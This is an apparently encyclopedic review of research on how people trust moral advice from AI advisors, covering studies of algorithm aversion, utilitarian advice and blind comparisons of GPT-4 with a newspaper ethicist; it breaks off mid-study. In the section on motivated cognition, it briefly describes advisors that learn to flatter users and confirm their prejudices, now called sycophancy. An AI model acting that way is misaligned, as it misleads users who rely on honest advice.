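# How people trust and use moral advice from AI

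## What artificial moral advisors are and why psychologists doubted them

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that advises a person on what is morally right to do, while the person makes the decision. The idea comes from a philosophical debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. Contributors at first mostly discussed drugs and genetic changes. Software is a milder proposal because people can choose whether to use it. Psychologists have since studied how people respond to moral advice from machines, and found that people often rate an AI advisor as less trustworthy than a human expert, yet its advice influences them about as much.

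### The proposal

*The Artificial Moral Advisor*, by the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), sets out the design that later critics argue with. It starts with small ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but picks the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents end up. A shopper who wants free-range eggs goes by the picture on the box. Both lack the facts and time to do what they intend. In other cases the cause is emotion or prejudice, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of people with egalitarian principles.

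The advisor would work much like a restaurant app with moral criteria added. The user would enter principles or goals, such as animal welfare or fair pay for staff. The software would then gather the relevant facts, work out which option best meets those criteria, and return a recommendation or a ranking. For the many people who have no moral theory to enter, it would build a set of rules from their answers to questions about what is right in various situations. A user who wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version with criteria set by a Catholic expert.

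The advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and reacts to it impartially. Like Firth's observer, the advisor is disinterested, favouring no person or thing unless the user instructs it to. It is also dispassionate, so no emotion affects its output, although it may recommend compassion or anger to the user. Finally, it is consistent, always giving the same advice when the criteria and facts are the same. But Firth's observer judges absolutely, while the advisor only works out what follows from the user's principles. Since those principles might be immoral, a panel of moral experts would set baseline limits. For instance, the software would never advise killing or stealing, even though Giubilini and Savulescu accept that in rare cases either might be right.

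The philosophers Lara and Deckers prefer a Socratic assistant, which aims to improve the user's reasoning through critical dialogue instead of giving the answer. Today's general chatbots fit neither description. Their users describe a problem in ordinary words and seldom state any principles. Any moral outlook in the reply comes largely from the developer's training, and rewording the question can change the answer.

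People nevertheless take their problems to chatbots. Ipsos, in *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, surveyed 2,189 British adults in July 2025 and found that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week. A separate poll that month, described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, found that 27% of adult internet users had significant social or emotional dealings with AI. Of those, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. That is about one in seven adult internet users, and the true share is probably higher because the pollsters put the question only to the 27%. They did not ask specifically about moral advice, but how to treat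 a difficult relative is often a moral question.

People do not always trust the chatbots they ask for advice. In a Singapore survey reported in VnExpress' *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*, 75.3% of respondents said chatbots could offer harmful advice.

### The objection from moral psychology

Whether such an advisor would help anyone depends on how human moral judgment works, and Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, think the proposal is mistaken about this. Yuxin Liu and Adam Moore, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the paper with Jamie Webb and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Their claims about users of a moral advisor are predictions based on existing research, since they ran no new experiment.

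To set up the advisor, a user has to report a set of moral values. Liu and colleagues first object that nobody has a fixed set to report. People judge the same harm differently depending on whether it comes from an action or an omission, whether it involves physical contact, and whether it would have happened anyway. Their values also change over time, sometimes abruptly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder.

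Liu and colleagues trace this to two systems that jointly control judgment. One attaches learned values directly to actions, so that pushing a person feels wrong whatever the result. The other estimates each action's consequences. The influence of each system varies with experience, time, the complexity of the task and the person's goals, so the same person can answer two structurally identical problems differently. If this is right, people construct their values as the occasion requires, and there is no moment when a user could enter their true values free of bias.

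Liu and colleagues don't regard the variation as a defect either, since people need it to cope with new social situations. For example, they note that people assign blame by looking at who caused the harm, whether the person meant it and how bad it was, while praise depends mainly on motive. A user who assumes that praise and blame should mirror each other might tell the advisor to treat them alike, and the resulting advice would conflict with the different roles they play in social life.

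The experts' baseline limits also cause problems. A rule against racial discrimination conflicts with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and a rule against violence conflicts with tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu call such exceptions rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that values conflict every day.

Even if the advisor produces a recommendation, the user must still decide whether to follow it, and that decision is another moral judgment, open to the same biases and framing effects as the first. Liu and colleagues use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who cannot choose between going to war and staying with a mother who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he already knows roughly what the priest will say, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the advisor. They also raise the problem of the criterion, which comes from the ancient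 sceptic Sextus Empiricus. The user needs a standard to tell good moral advice from bad, but a user who already has that standard has little need for the advisor.

Liu and colleagues also point to motivated cognition, the tendency to accept information that fits one's worldview and attack information that does not. They expect users to follow the advice they like and ignore the rest, which would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Software that learns from its users would make this worse, because it would track which recommendations a user accepts, offer more like them, and end up confirming the user's prejudices. This is now called sycophancy, and researchers have since measured it in chatbots.

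They also worry about users who follow the advisor without thinking. Such users don't have to understand how a recommendation follows from the values they entered, and moral judgment, like other skills, may weaken without practice. An advisor that is always available also has no built-in point at which it steps back and lets the user manage alone, as a good human mentor eventually does.

Liu and colleagues would still accept a narrower advisor for doctors who face ethical dilemmas. Trained clinical ethicists could help design it, patient records could supply data, and the software could weigh the four principles doctors already learn (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice) in a particular case. Meier reports in a conference abstract that a team of engineers and ethicists built an early working version whose recommendations stay close to those of human ethicists. But that result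 concerns the content of the advice, and Liu and colleagues worry equally about the doctors, who would bring the same biases to it and could lose the same skills. They also point to IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as a model. Watson recommended cancer treatments based only on disease-free survival, without considering what patients valued, and IBM shelved the project in 2020.

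Liu (2023) wrote in *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors* that moral advisors may be useful as sources of information, in specific contexts, and in situations that are not emergencies. This differs slightly from the 2022 paper, which had counted the emergencies of hospital work in the clinical advisor's favour.

### The belief-alignment studies

Liu and colleagues could cite direct evidence for the claim that people welcome AI verdicts that suit them. Liu and Moore (2022), in *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect...*, ran two online experiments, with 202 and 302 participants. Each participant read about a reliable AI system that checks decisions in a bank or a court and flags one official as statistically out of line. Some findings suited liberal intuitions, such as one against a loan manager who turned down same-sex couples unusually often, while others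 suited conservative intuitions, such as one against a judge who ruled against polluting companies far more than average. Participants read two scenarios in one experiment and one in the other, then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the official should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment, and whether the AI was fair.

Understanding the results requires two statistical terms. An effect size is a measure of how large a difference is, often in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. A statistical interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when the political slant of a scenario affects left-wing and right-wing readers differently.

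In the first experiment, participants of average politics were 0.58 standard deviations less willing to act on a verdict with a conservative slant than on one with a liberal slant. Among participants one unit further to the right on the standardised political scale, this gap was 0.30 smaller, at 0.28. Liu and Moore call this interaction between participants' politics and the verdict's slant the belief-alignment effect. In the second experiment, the effect was 0.28. The effect on trust was only 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, and both uncertainty intervals included zero. Participants' willingness to act on a verdict thus depended partly on whether it matched their politics, while their stated trust in the AI barely changed.

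That split has since become less clear. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, reanalysed both experiments and added a third, for a total of 804 participants after exclusions. In the third, they asked people directly about LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection instead of relying on their general politics. Alignment affected willingness to act on both issues, by 0.22 and 0.29. It also affected perceived fairness, but it affected trust only on LGBTQ+ rights, by 0.12. In the reanalysis, the second original experiment showed an alignment effect on trust of 0.20. That result calls for some caution because the 2025 model assumed at the outset an effect of about 0.3 on every outcome, which pulls smaller estimates upwards.

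These findings support the 2022 argument less than they might seem to. The AI judged a stranger's conduct and gave participants no advice about their own. The experiments didn't test the same verdicts from a human expert, so the effect may have nothing to do with AI. A liberal who declines to investigate a judge for ruling against polluters may also think the judge did nothing wrong, without distorting the evidence. Liu and Moore grant in 2025 that alignment effects can sometimes be rational. Their samples also leaned left, and the effect in the first two experiments was stronger among liberals, the reverse of what they had predicted. Average willingness to act in those experiments was about 3.9 out of 5, so participants mostly went along with the AI, with only a moderate tilt towards verdicts they liked.

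### Whether unstable judgment defeats the proposal

Giubilini and Savulescu could accept much of this psychology. They cite similar research but draw the opposite conclusion, that people need help because emotion and irrelevant detail sway their judgment. If a user gives opposite verdicts on the same case worded two ways, notices, and calls one of them a mistake, then a device that holds the user to a stated principle has worked as intended. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a different design, with the allocation of donor kidneys as its test case, and also treats ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgment as problems for AI to correct.

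But some variation in moral judgment reflects learning. A person who thinks differently about racial justice after seeing the Floyd video has arguably understood something, and an advisor still using last year's settings would base its advice on a view they were right to abandon. Liu and colleagues add that no objective standard determines which description of a case is correct, so the software cannot simply remove the framing. The proposal needs a way to tell noise from learning, and neither side offers one.

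How much unstable values matter depends on the decision. With the empty cup, they do little harm because the goal is steady and only the facts are missing. Liu's later allowance for AI as a source of information covers that case. At the other extreme, Sartre's young man has two values and no ranking of them, so more facts would not settle his question, and an advisor that needs the ranking as input cannot advise him. The personal problems people bring to chatbots presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

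Giubilini and Savulescu answer the charge of rigidity by saying that their advisor can ask about the user's criteria on each occasion. They also welcome advice that strikes the user as wrong. Suppose someone wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way, doing whatever brings the best total consequences, and the advisor says they should give half their income to charity. They might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and change their instructions. Either way, they move towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together.

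An advisor that adjusts to its user's reactions could learn to flatter, but one that stays fixed goes out of date. This looks like the most serious difficulty in the 2022 paper, and it depends on what people actually do with moral advice they dislike. If they stop and reconsider, Giubilini and Savulescu's mechanism works.

The more philosophical objections are weaker. People often recognise a good reason that they would never have thought of themselves, so a user can judge advice without already possessing it. Sartre's point applies to priests as much as to software, and it shows that the user remains responsible for the choice, which Giubilini and Savulescu never denied. The two worries about users also involve different mistakes, since people who lose their moral skills follow the advisor too readily, and people who use it to back up what they already think follow it too selectively. Both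 could happen, to different people or on different questions, and only experiments can show how often.

### What the experiments measure

Experimenters have measured four things that are easily confused. Rated trust is how trustworthy participants say an advisor is, usually on a numbered scale, and Myers and Everett (2025) focus on it in their work on distrust of machine advisors. Choice of advisor is whom participants pick when they can have either a human or a machine; Sartre's young man reveals himself through his choice of advisor when he goes to the priest. Change of judgment is the difference between moral verdicts before and after advice, or between the verdicts of people who received different advice. Behaviour is what people then do, for example whether they give away money they could keep. The last two are forms of uptake, the extent to which a person moves towards the advice.

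A result on one measure cannot be assumed to hold for the others. Liu and Moore's "willingness to act" is a stated opinion about an imaginary official, not behaviour. They also cite Aydin and Malle (2024), who found that human and AI legal advisors were equally persuasive even though participants trusted the humans more. A participant who changes their judgment may have weighed the advisor's reasons and found them good, or may have adopted the verdict only because the advisor gave it, which philosophers call moral deference.

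## Distrust of machine advisors and of utilitarian advice

Before psychologists studied trust in moral advice from machines, they asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions. They already knew about algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer or trust a human over an algorithm even when the two perform equally well or give the same answer. Early experiments found strong aversion when lives were at stake. Researchers proposed different explanations for it, which lead to different predictions about advice.

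### Machines that decide

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of online experiments with people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a decision that either a person or a computer would make, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make it. For life-and-death choices on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee of people scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80.

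Participants might have expected the computers to choose badly, so Bigman and Gray also told them the outcome. In one scenario, a doctor or a computer approved a risky operation on a child, who recovered fully. Participants still preferred the doctor to make the decision, by 3.43 to 2.71. In another experiment, a drone strike either killed a terrorist or missed him and killed four children. Success made both the officer and the computer more acceptable, but the gap between them did not change significantly.

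Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to the kind of mind people see in machines. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. Participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and only 1.20 for experience, while they rated the parole committee 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability, but this correlation cannot establish that perceived mind causes acceptance. To test this more directly, they gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. Participants credited it with somewhat more feeling than a flat-voiced version (1.95 against 1.14), but found it no more acceptable as a decision-maker.

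Evidence of a computer's skill made people more willing to accept it only when they could compare it with a doctor. When participants chose between a doctor and a computer that both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But among participants who rated only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings.

Bigman and Gray tested a machine as an advisor only once. They asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation. Sixty-four chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 4 the computer alone, so most accepted a machine as an advisor. Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive, and it provides little evidence about trust in moral advice. Participants did not rate the advisor, and they could not choose a doctor advised by another person. They may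 also have assumed that the computer would estimate the odds of survival and the doctor would judge whether the risk was right.

### Why people might expect machines to be utilitarian

Other research examines what people expect a machine to choose. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, on a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone can harm or kill one person to save several others. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to make the sacrifice, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

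But people do not always want robots to save the larger number. Scheutz and Malle point out that the death in the 2015 scenario was a side effect of saving the others. When they tested a version in which the agent uses the victim as a means to save the group, participants judged the sacrifice worse than inaction for robots and humans alike. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, that removed the option of doing nothing. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident.

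Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, think people are averse to algorithms making moral decisions because they expect algorithms to maximise. A maximiser picks a measurable outcome in advance and takes whatever option is expected to do best on it, as a navigation app does with travel time. In the first study, participants each considered one of seven areas of decision-making, and thought an algorithm more likely than a human to decide this way. In later studies, participants were less willing to accept algorithms in areas they saw as more morally charged, partly because they thought maximising was the wrong approach there. This was new evidence that morality itself makes a difference, because Bigman and Gray had not compared moral with non-moral decisions. Participants also objected to human employees trained to maximise, which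 suggests that they dislike maximising itself as well as the use of algorithms.

Dietvorst and Bartels advise organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact, according to Chicago Booth, where both work. The algorithm would then be only an advisor, but people might still object to it. If they distrust machines because machines can't feel, an AI advisor should lose trust whatever it recommends. But if the reason is that machines maximise outcomes, an AI should regain some trust when it advises against killing one person to save five.

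### The same advice from a human and from an AI

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) collected data that can help separate these explanations. They ran four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom and preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses.

Research on moral advice from AI has built on studies of how people see humans who give utilitarian answers. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man to his death would save five people on the tracks below. Everett and colleagues found in 2016 that participants had less trust in someone who would push the man than in someone who refused, both in their ratings and in an economic game. People may see someone who won't use others for the greater good as a safer partner, or they may find utilitarians less predictable. The loss of trust is smaller when the utilitarian says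 the choice was very difficult.

In Study 1, 1,008 participants read about either human experts or AI advisors. Each participant judged two dilemmas, with a different advisor for each. They first gave their own view of the dilemma, then saw the advisor's recommendation with a one-sentence reason. Utilitarian advisors appealed to the greater good, and non-utilitarian advisors to the duty not to kill. In one dilemma, killing someone was a means to saving others, as when a character can smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when a character can redirect poisonous gas from a room of patients into a room with one person in it.

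Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them on other issues, and would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. Utilitarian advice lowered trust when the death was a means of saving others and raised it when the death was a side effect. Perhaps participants just trusted advisors who agreed with them, since about 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the means cases.

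Myers and Everett dealt with this by giving each participant an agreement score from −3 to 3. In the gas dilemma, participants rated their own view from 1 (definitely do not redirect the gas) to 7 (definitely redirect it). Myers and Everett subtracted 4 from this rating and reversed the sign if the advisor recommended against redirecting. Someone who answered 6 therefore scores 2 if the advisor recommends redirecting and −2 if the advisor recommends against it. Someone who answered 2 also scores 2 if the advisor recommends against redirecting. If the first person, scoring 2, trusts the utilitarian advisor less than the second trusts the non-utilitarian one, disagreement can't be the reason, because both agree with their advisors to the same degree.

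With agreement held constant, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisors more in both kinds of dilemma, even in the side-effect cases, where most of them had favoured the sacrifice. But agreement predicted trust far more strongly. In the means cases, its standardised coefficient (the predicted change in trust, in standard deviations) was 0.58, compared with 0.09 for the type of advice. Myers and Everett call the remaining preference for non-utilitarian advisors small. The agreement score also covers only the verdict, so a participant who would redirect the gas with great reluctance might still dislike an advisor who justifies it with one line about the greater good.

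### Helping strangers and expecting to disagree

Most people resist two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm one person for a greater total good, and impartial beneficence is counting strangers' interests equally with those of oneself, family and friends. However, in a study of about 23,000 people in 22 countries during the pandemic, Everett and colleagues found that political leaders gained trust by endorsing impartial beneficence, for example by sending medicine wherever it would do the most good. An AI advisor is also supposed to be impartial, so it might have gained trust in the same way.

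In Study 2, with 1,030 participants, Myers and Everett compared the means dilemmas with two dilemmas about helping. In one, an engineer can spend a week building homes for charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. In the other, a man can donate to an effective charity abroad or help pay for a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less on both kinds of dilemma, and they again trusted AI advisors less than human ones.

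Only 22% of participants favoured the impartial option in the helping dilemmas, and the penalty for recommending it was no longer significant once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Participants seem to have rated those advisors lower because they thought the advice was wrong. The penalty for recommending instrumental harm remained after the same control, although participants' own opinions on those cases were almost evenly split.

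Participants in Study 2 reported being more surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from a human than from an AI, and more surprised by non-utilitarian advice when it came from an AI. They also tended to place less trust in advisors who surprised them.

Both studies asked participants whether they expected the advisor to match their views on a different moral problem. Agreeing once with a human advisor raised that expectation more than agreeing once with an AI. Myers and Everett interpret this as people treating good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. They also write that agreement with the AI made participants expect less agreement in future, but the statistic they report shows only that the relationship between current and expected agreement differed between human and AI advisors. The caution about AI may be reasonable, because a person who shares your view on one hard case probably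 also shares much of your background, while one good answer from an unfamiliar machine is weaker evidence about its next one.

This makes it harder for developers to win trust by having an advisor say what users already think. Refusing to endorse a killing did not clearly restore trust in AI advisors, which counts against the idea that people distrust them only for maximising. But one refusal may not persuade people that the machine has stopped maximising, and the doubts about future agreement fit that possibility. Neither study measured how much feeling participants saw in the advisors, so the explanation of aversion based on perceived mind remains untested for advice.

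### Which answers people take for a machine's

In Studies 3a and 3b, Myers and Everett removed the labels. Participants saw how several advisors answered three versions of the same dilemma and rated their trust in each advisor. They learned only afterward that at least one advisor was an AI, and then guessed which.

Study 3a, with 189 participants, used the crying baby dilemma. One advisor always opposed smothering the baby. A second approved when the number of people in hiding rose from five to 100, a change that arguably matters morally. A third ignored the number but approved when the method changed from a hand to a pillow. Myers and Everett had predicted that participants would trust the second advisor most and think it the most human. Instead, participants most trusted the advisor who always opposed the killing, and they most often took the erratic third advisor for the AI. However,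 most participants thought the killing wrong even to save 100 people, so the second advisor may not have seemed sensible to them.

Study 3b had 377 participants. Myers and Everett chose a case that had divided opinion more evenly in a pilot, in which a man with a bomb tells an employee to kill one colleague at random, or everyone else in the building will die. The study also added an advisor who always recommended the killing.

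| Advisor in Study 3b | Kill one to save five | Same case, with a woman choosing | Kill one to save about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Participants again put the most trust in the advisor who never recommended killing and the least in the erratic one. When asked which of the four advisors was most likely to be the AI, 48.5% picked the one who was always utilitarian, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. When asked which was most likely to be human, the largest group, 38.2%, picked the one who never recommended killing. The stereotype of AI as erratic, found in Study 3a, no longer prevailed once participants could choose an advisor who was always utilitarian.

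In Myers and Everett's study, consistency clearly increased trust only when the advisor refused the utilitarian option every time. Trust in the advisor who was always utilitarian did not differ significantly from trust in the one whose advice depended on the numbers. These results do not fully support their conclusion that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds, even for good reasons. Giubilini and Savulescu count consistency among their advisor's virtues, but consistently applying utilitarian principles might earn it little trust.

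### Whether utilitarian advice costs an AI more

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary from the project itself, says that people trust artificial moral advisors less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". A reader could easily misread this as a finding that utilitarian advice damages trust in an AI more than trust in a human.

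In the main analyses of Studies 1 and 2, the effect of utilitarian advice on trust did not differ significantly between human and AI advisors. The one significant difference was for instrumental harm in Study 2, where utilitarian advice reduced trust in humans more than in AI when agreement was held constant. People trust an AI that gives unpopular utilitarian advice less both because it is an AI and because of the advice, which may be why the results are misread as showing that such advice reduces trust in AI more than in humans.

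Myers and Everett suggest that AI could raise options that deserve consideration but that a human would hesitate to voice for fear of seeming callous, because an AI loses less by mentioning them. The 2015 robot experiments offer some support, since participants blamed robots more than humans for not choosing the sacrifice.

However, this suggestion is based on a single result that did not appear in the corresponding analysis of Study 1. The advisors in these studies also recommended the sacrifice outright rather than raising it as a possibility. Someone still has to act on the idea, and participants said they would blame a person more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. Some of the disapproval might therefore pass from the advisor to the user.

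Myers and Everett also warn developers not to make AI advisors avoid utilitarian advice just to gain trust. Utilitarian advice may sometimes be right, and an advisor that withholds it to please people becomes less worthy of their trust.

### How far the distrust extends

"Distrust" in these studies means less trust than in a human expert, and participants still tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the scale. The advisors were imaginary, gave one-line reasons and could not answer questions. The human was described as drawing on knowledge of ethics and similar cases, and the AI as drawing on advances in machine learning, so they differed in more than the label. All the participants lived in the UK, and Myers and Everett submitted the paper in July 2024, before people had today's chatbots to judge by. They deliberately avoided imitating ChatGPT, so their results may not carry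 over to ratings of real chatbot advice.

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a live chatbot, which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao ran with 447 people in China, mostly young, urban and well educated. Participants spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. They then read a dilemma with either mild or life-and-death stakes, and the chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harming one person for the sake of others or rejected doing so.

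The chatbot's manner had little effect by itself. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and feeling in the formal one, especially if it gave the utilitarian answer. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that accepted the sacrifice than to one that refused. Zhang suggests that they may have interpreted accepting the sacrifice as concern for the people saved rather than cold calculation. This complicates the idea that utilitarian advice makes a machine seem heartless, though participants could see emotion in a chatbot without trusting it. The experiment had no human advisor for comparison, so it cannot show whether talking to a chatbot reduces algorithm aversion.

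Distrust can also have different sources. Someone may doubt an advisor's competence or its values, and a single question about trustworthiness cannot separate the two. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ask whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They think this inference would be risky because, according to the orthogonality thesis from AI safety research, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. More capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who trust an advisor's morals because it is intelligent may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and would be misled by an equally intelligent model released without that training.

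## How people rate AI moral advice they have read

Myers and Everett used imaginary advisors. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers could show people real AI answers and ask how good they were. They could also separate people's opinions of the advice from their opinions of its source. In a blind comparison, participants rate texts without knowing who or what wrote them, while with source disclosure the experimenter tells them. If the texts and questions stay the same, any difference in the ratings comes from telling participants the source.

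### The first blind comparisons

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's and columnists' answers to 50 questions from ten advice columns, such as Dear Abby and Miss Manners. About 400 people each read one question with both answers. Most thought ChatGPT's answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, so the researchers ran a second survey with answers of matched length, and participants still preferred ChatGPT's. Participants could not tell which answer was ChatGPT's. Yet 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own.

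Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested moral explanations rather than advice. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or is not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of those written by 68 philosophy undergraduates. Judging by the passages, participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous than the students, but not more compassionate. Its lead was modest, with an average trustworthiness score of −1.54 on a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to 10 (choosing the student in all ten).

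Only seven participants suspected a computer's involvement before Aharoni and colleagues mentioned it. Once they knew that each pair contained a computer's text, 80% identified it in more than half of the pairs. Many said they recognized it by its word choice and length. Howe's participants may have failed at the same task because professional columnists write more like GPT-4 than students do, or because each participant saw only one pair and had no chance to notice a pattern.

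### GPT against the Ethicist

Two research teams compared AI moral advice with a higher standard than advice from undergraduates. They used The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first had people compare a GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary participants. People judged the model's explanations slightly better, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second study, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a later model, on 50 dilemmas without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. However, some of Appiah's columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could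 have learned from his answers.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) raise this problem and avoid it by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style, so that readers would compare the advice and not the prose. Their results therefore apply to a chatbot imitating a skilled columnist, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't give it an example to copy.

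A pilot study in 2023 included 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school, and 17 experts from an invited panel of academics, pastors and a rabbi. Some participants saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Across the three groups, GPT-4's answers scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference. Other participants saw both answers and chose the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall, with 59.6% for the online participants, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the MBA students. In separate analyses of each group, only the online participants' preference was significant.

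### What changes when readers know the source

The main experiment was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before Meincke and colleagues collected the data. The final sample was 642 people recruited online, who each considered five of the 20 dilemmas.

One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read an answer from each, with the sources named, and chose the AI's answer in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers with the sources hidden and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

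Meincke and colleagues conclude that reading the advice overcame much of people's aversion to AI, but they acknowledge that some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the other two said which answer was more useful to the person who wrote in. Someone can prefer a human advisor and still find a machine's text more useful. Most of Howe's participants wanted a human to answer their own question just after preferring ChatGPT's answer, although nobody had told them which answer was ChatGPT's.

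Comparing the second and third groups avoids this problem, because both read the same texts and answered the same question, and only the labels differed. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points. This effect is small compared with the strong preference for humans among people who had read nothing.

Meincke and colleagues also describe algorithm aversion as falling to 46.3% when the source is hidden. But that figure is the share of choices that went to Appiah's text, and readers can't mark down a text for being AI-written if they don't know which one the AI wrote.

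Participants in the second and third groups also rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the statistical model that Meincke and colleagues fitted to these ratings.

| Answer | Sources named | Sources hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's | 5.18 | 4.94 |

The labels lowered ratings of GPT-4's answers by about 0.15 and raised ratings of Appiah's by about 0.24. The drop for GPT-4 was not significant by itself. At least part of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be a tendency to rate answers higher when they are credited to a human expert. This analysis was exploratory, and an experiment that named only one source at a time would test the idea better.

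In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than the first group, who had not read any advice. These cases were less emotional than the others. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it seems plausible that people with a small practical problem would want a definite answer.

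In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had participants read moral judgments by humans and by older GPT-3.5 models, guess who had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the machine's judgments than with the humans'. Yet they agreed less with judgments they believed were a machine's, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but people could also be attributing judgments they dislike to a machine. Meincke and colleagues assigned the source labels at random, so their smaller effect is better evidence that knowing the source changes the evaluation.

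Disclosing that advice came from an AI thus makes people less likely to accept it. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let users consider the arguments before learning where they came from, but concede that this raises questions about manipulation. A user who cares whether moral advice comes from a person would have good reason to object to the delay.

### What cadets said about a robot's moral authority

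People who rate a newspaper column have no history with the advisor and no role in the decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with their advisor for three months in simulated command exercises. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human who provided the same support.

The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After making a first choice, the cadets received written advice from their advisor to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The same advisor then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they made a final choice.

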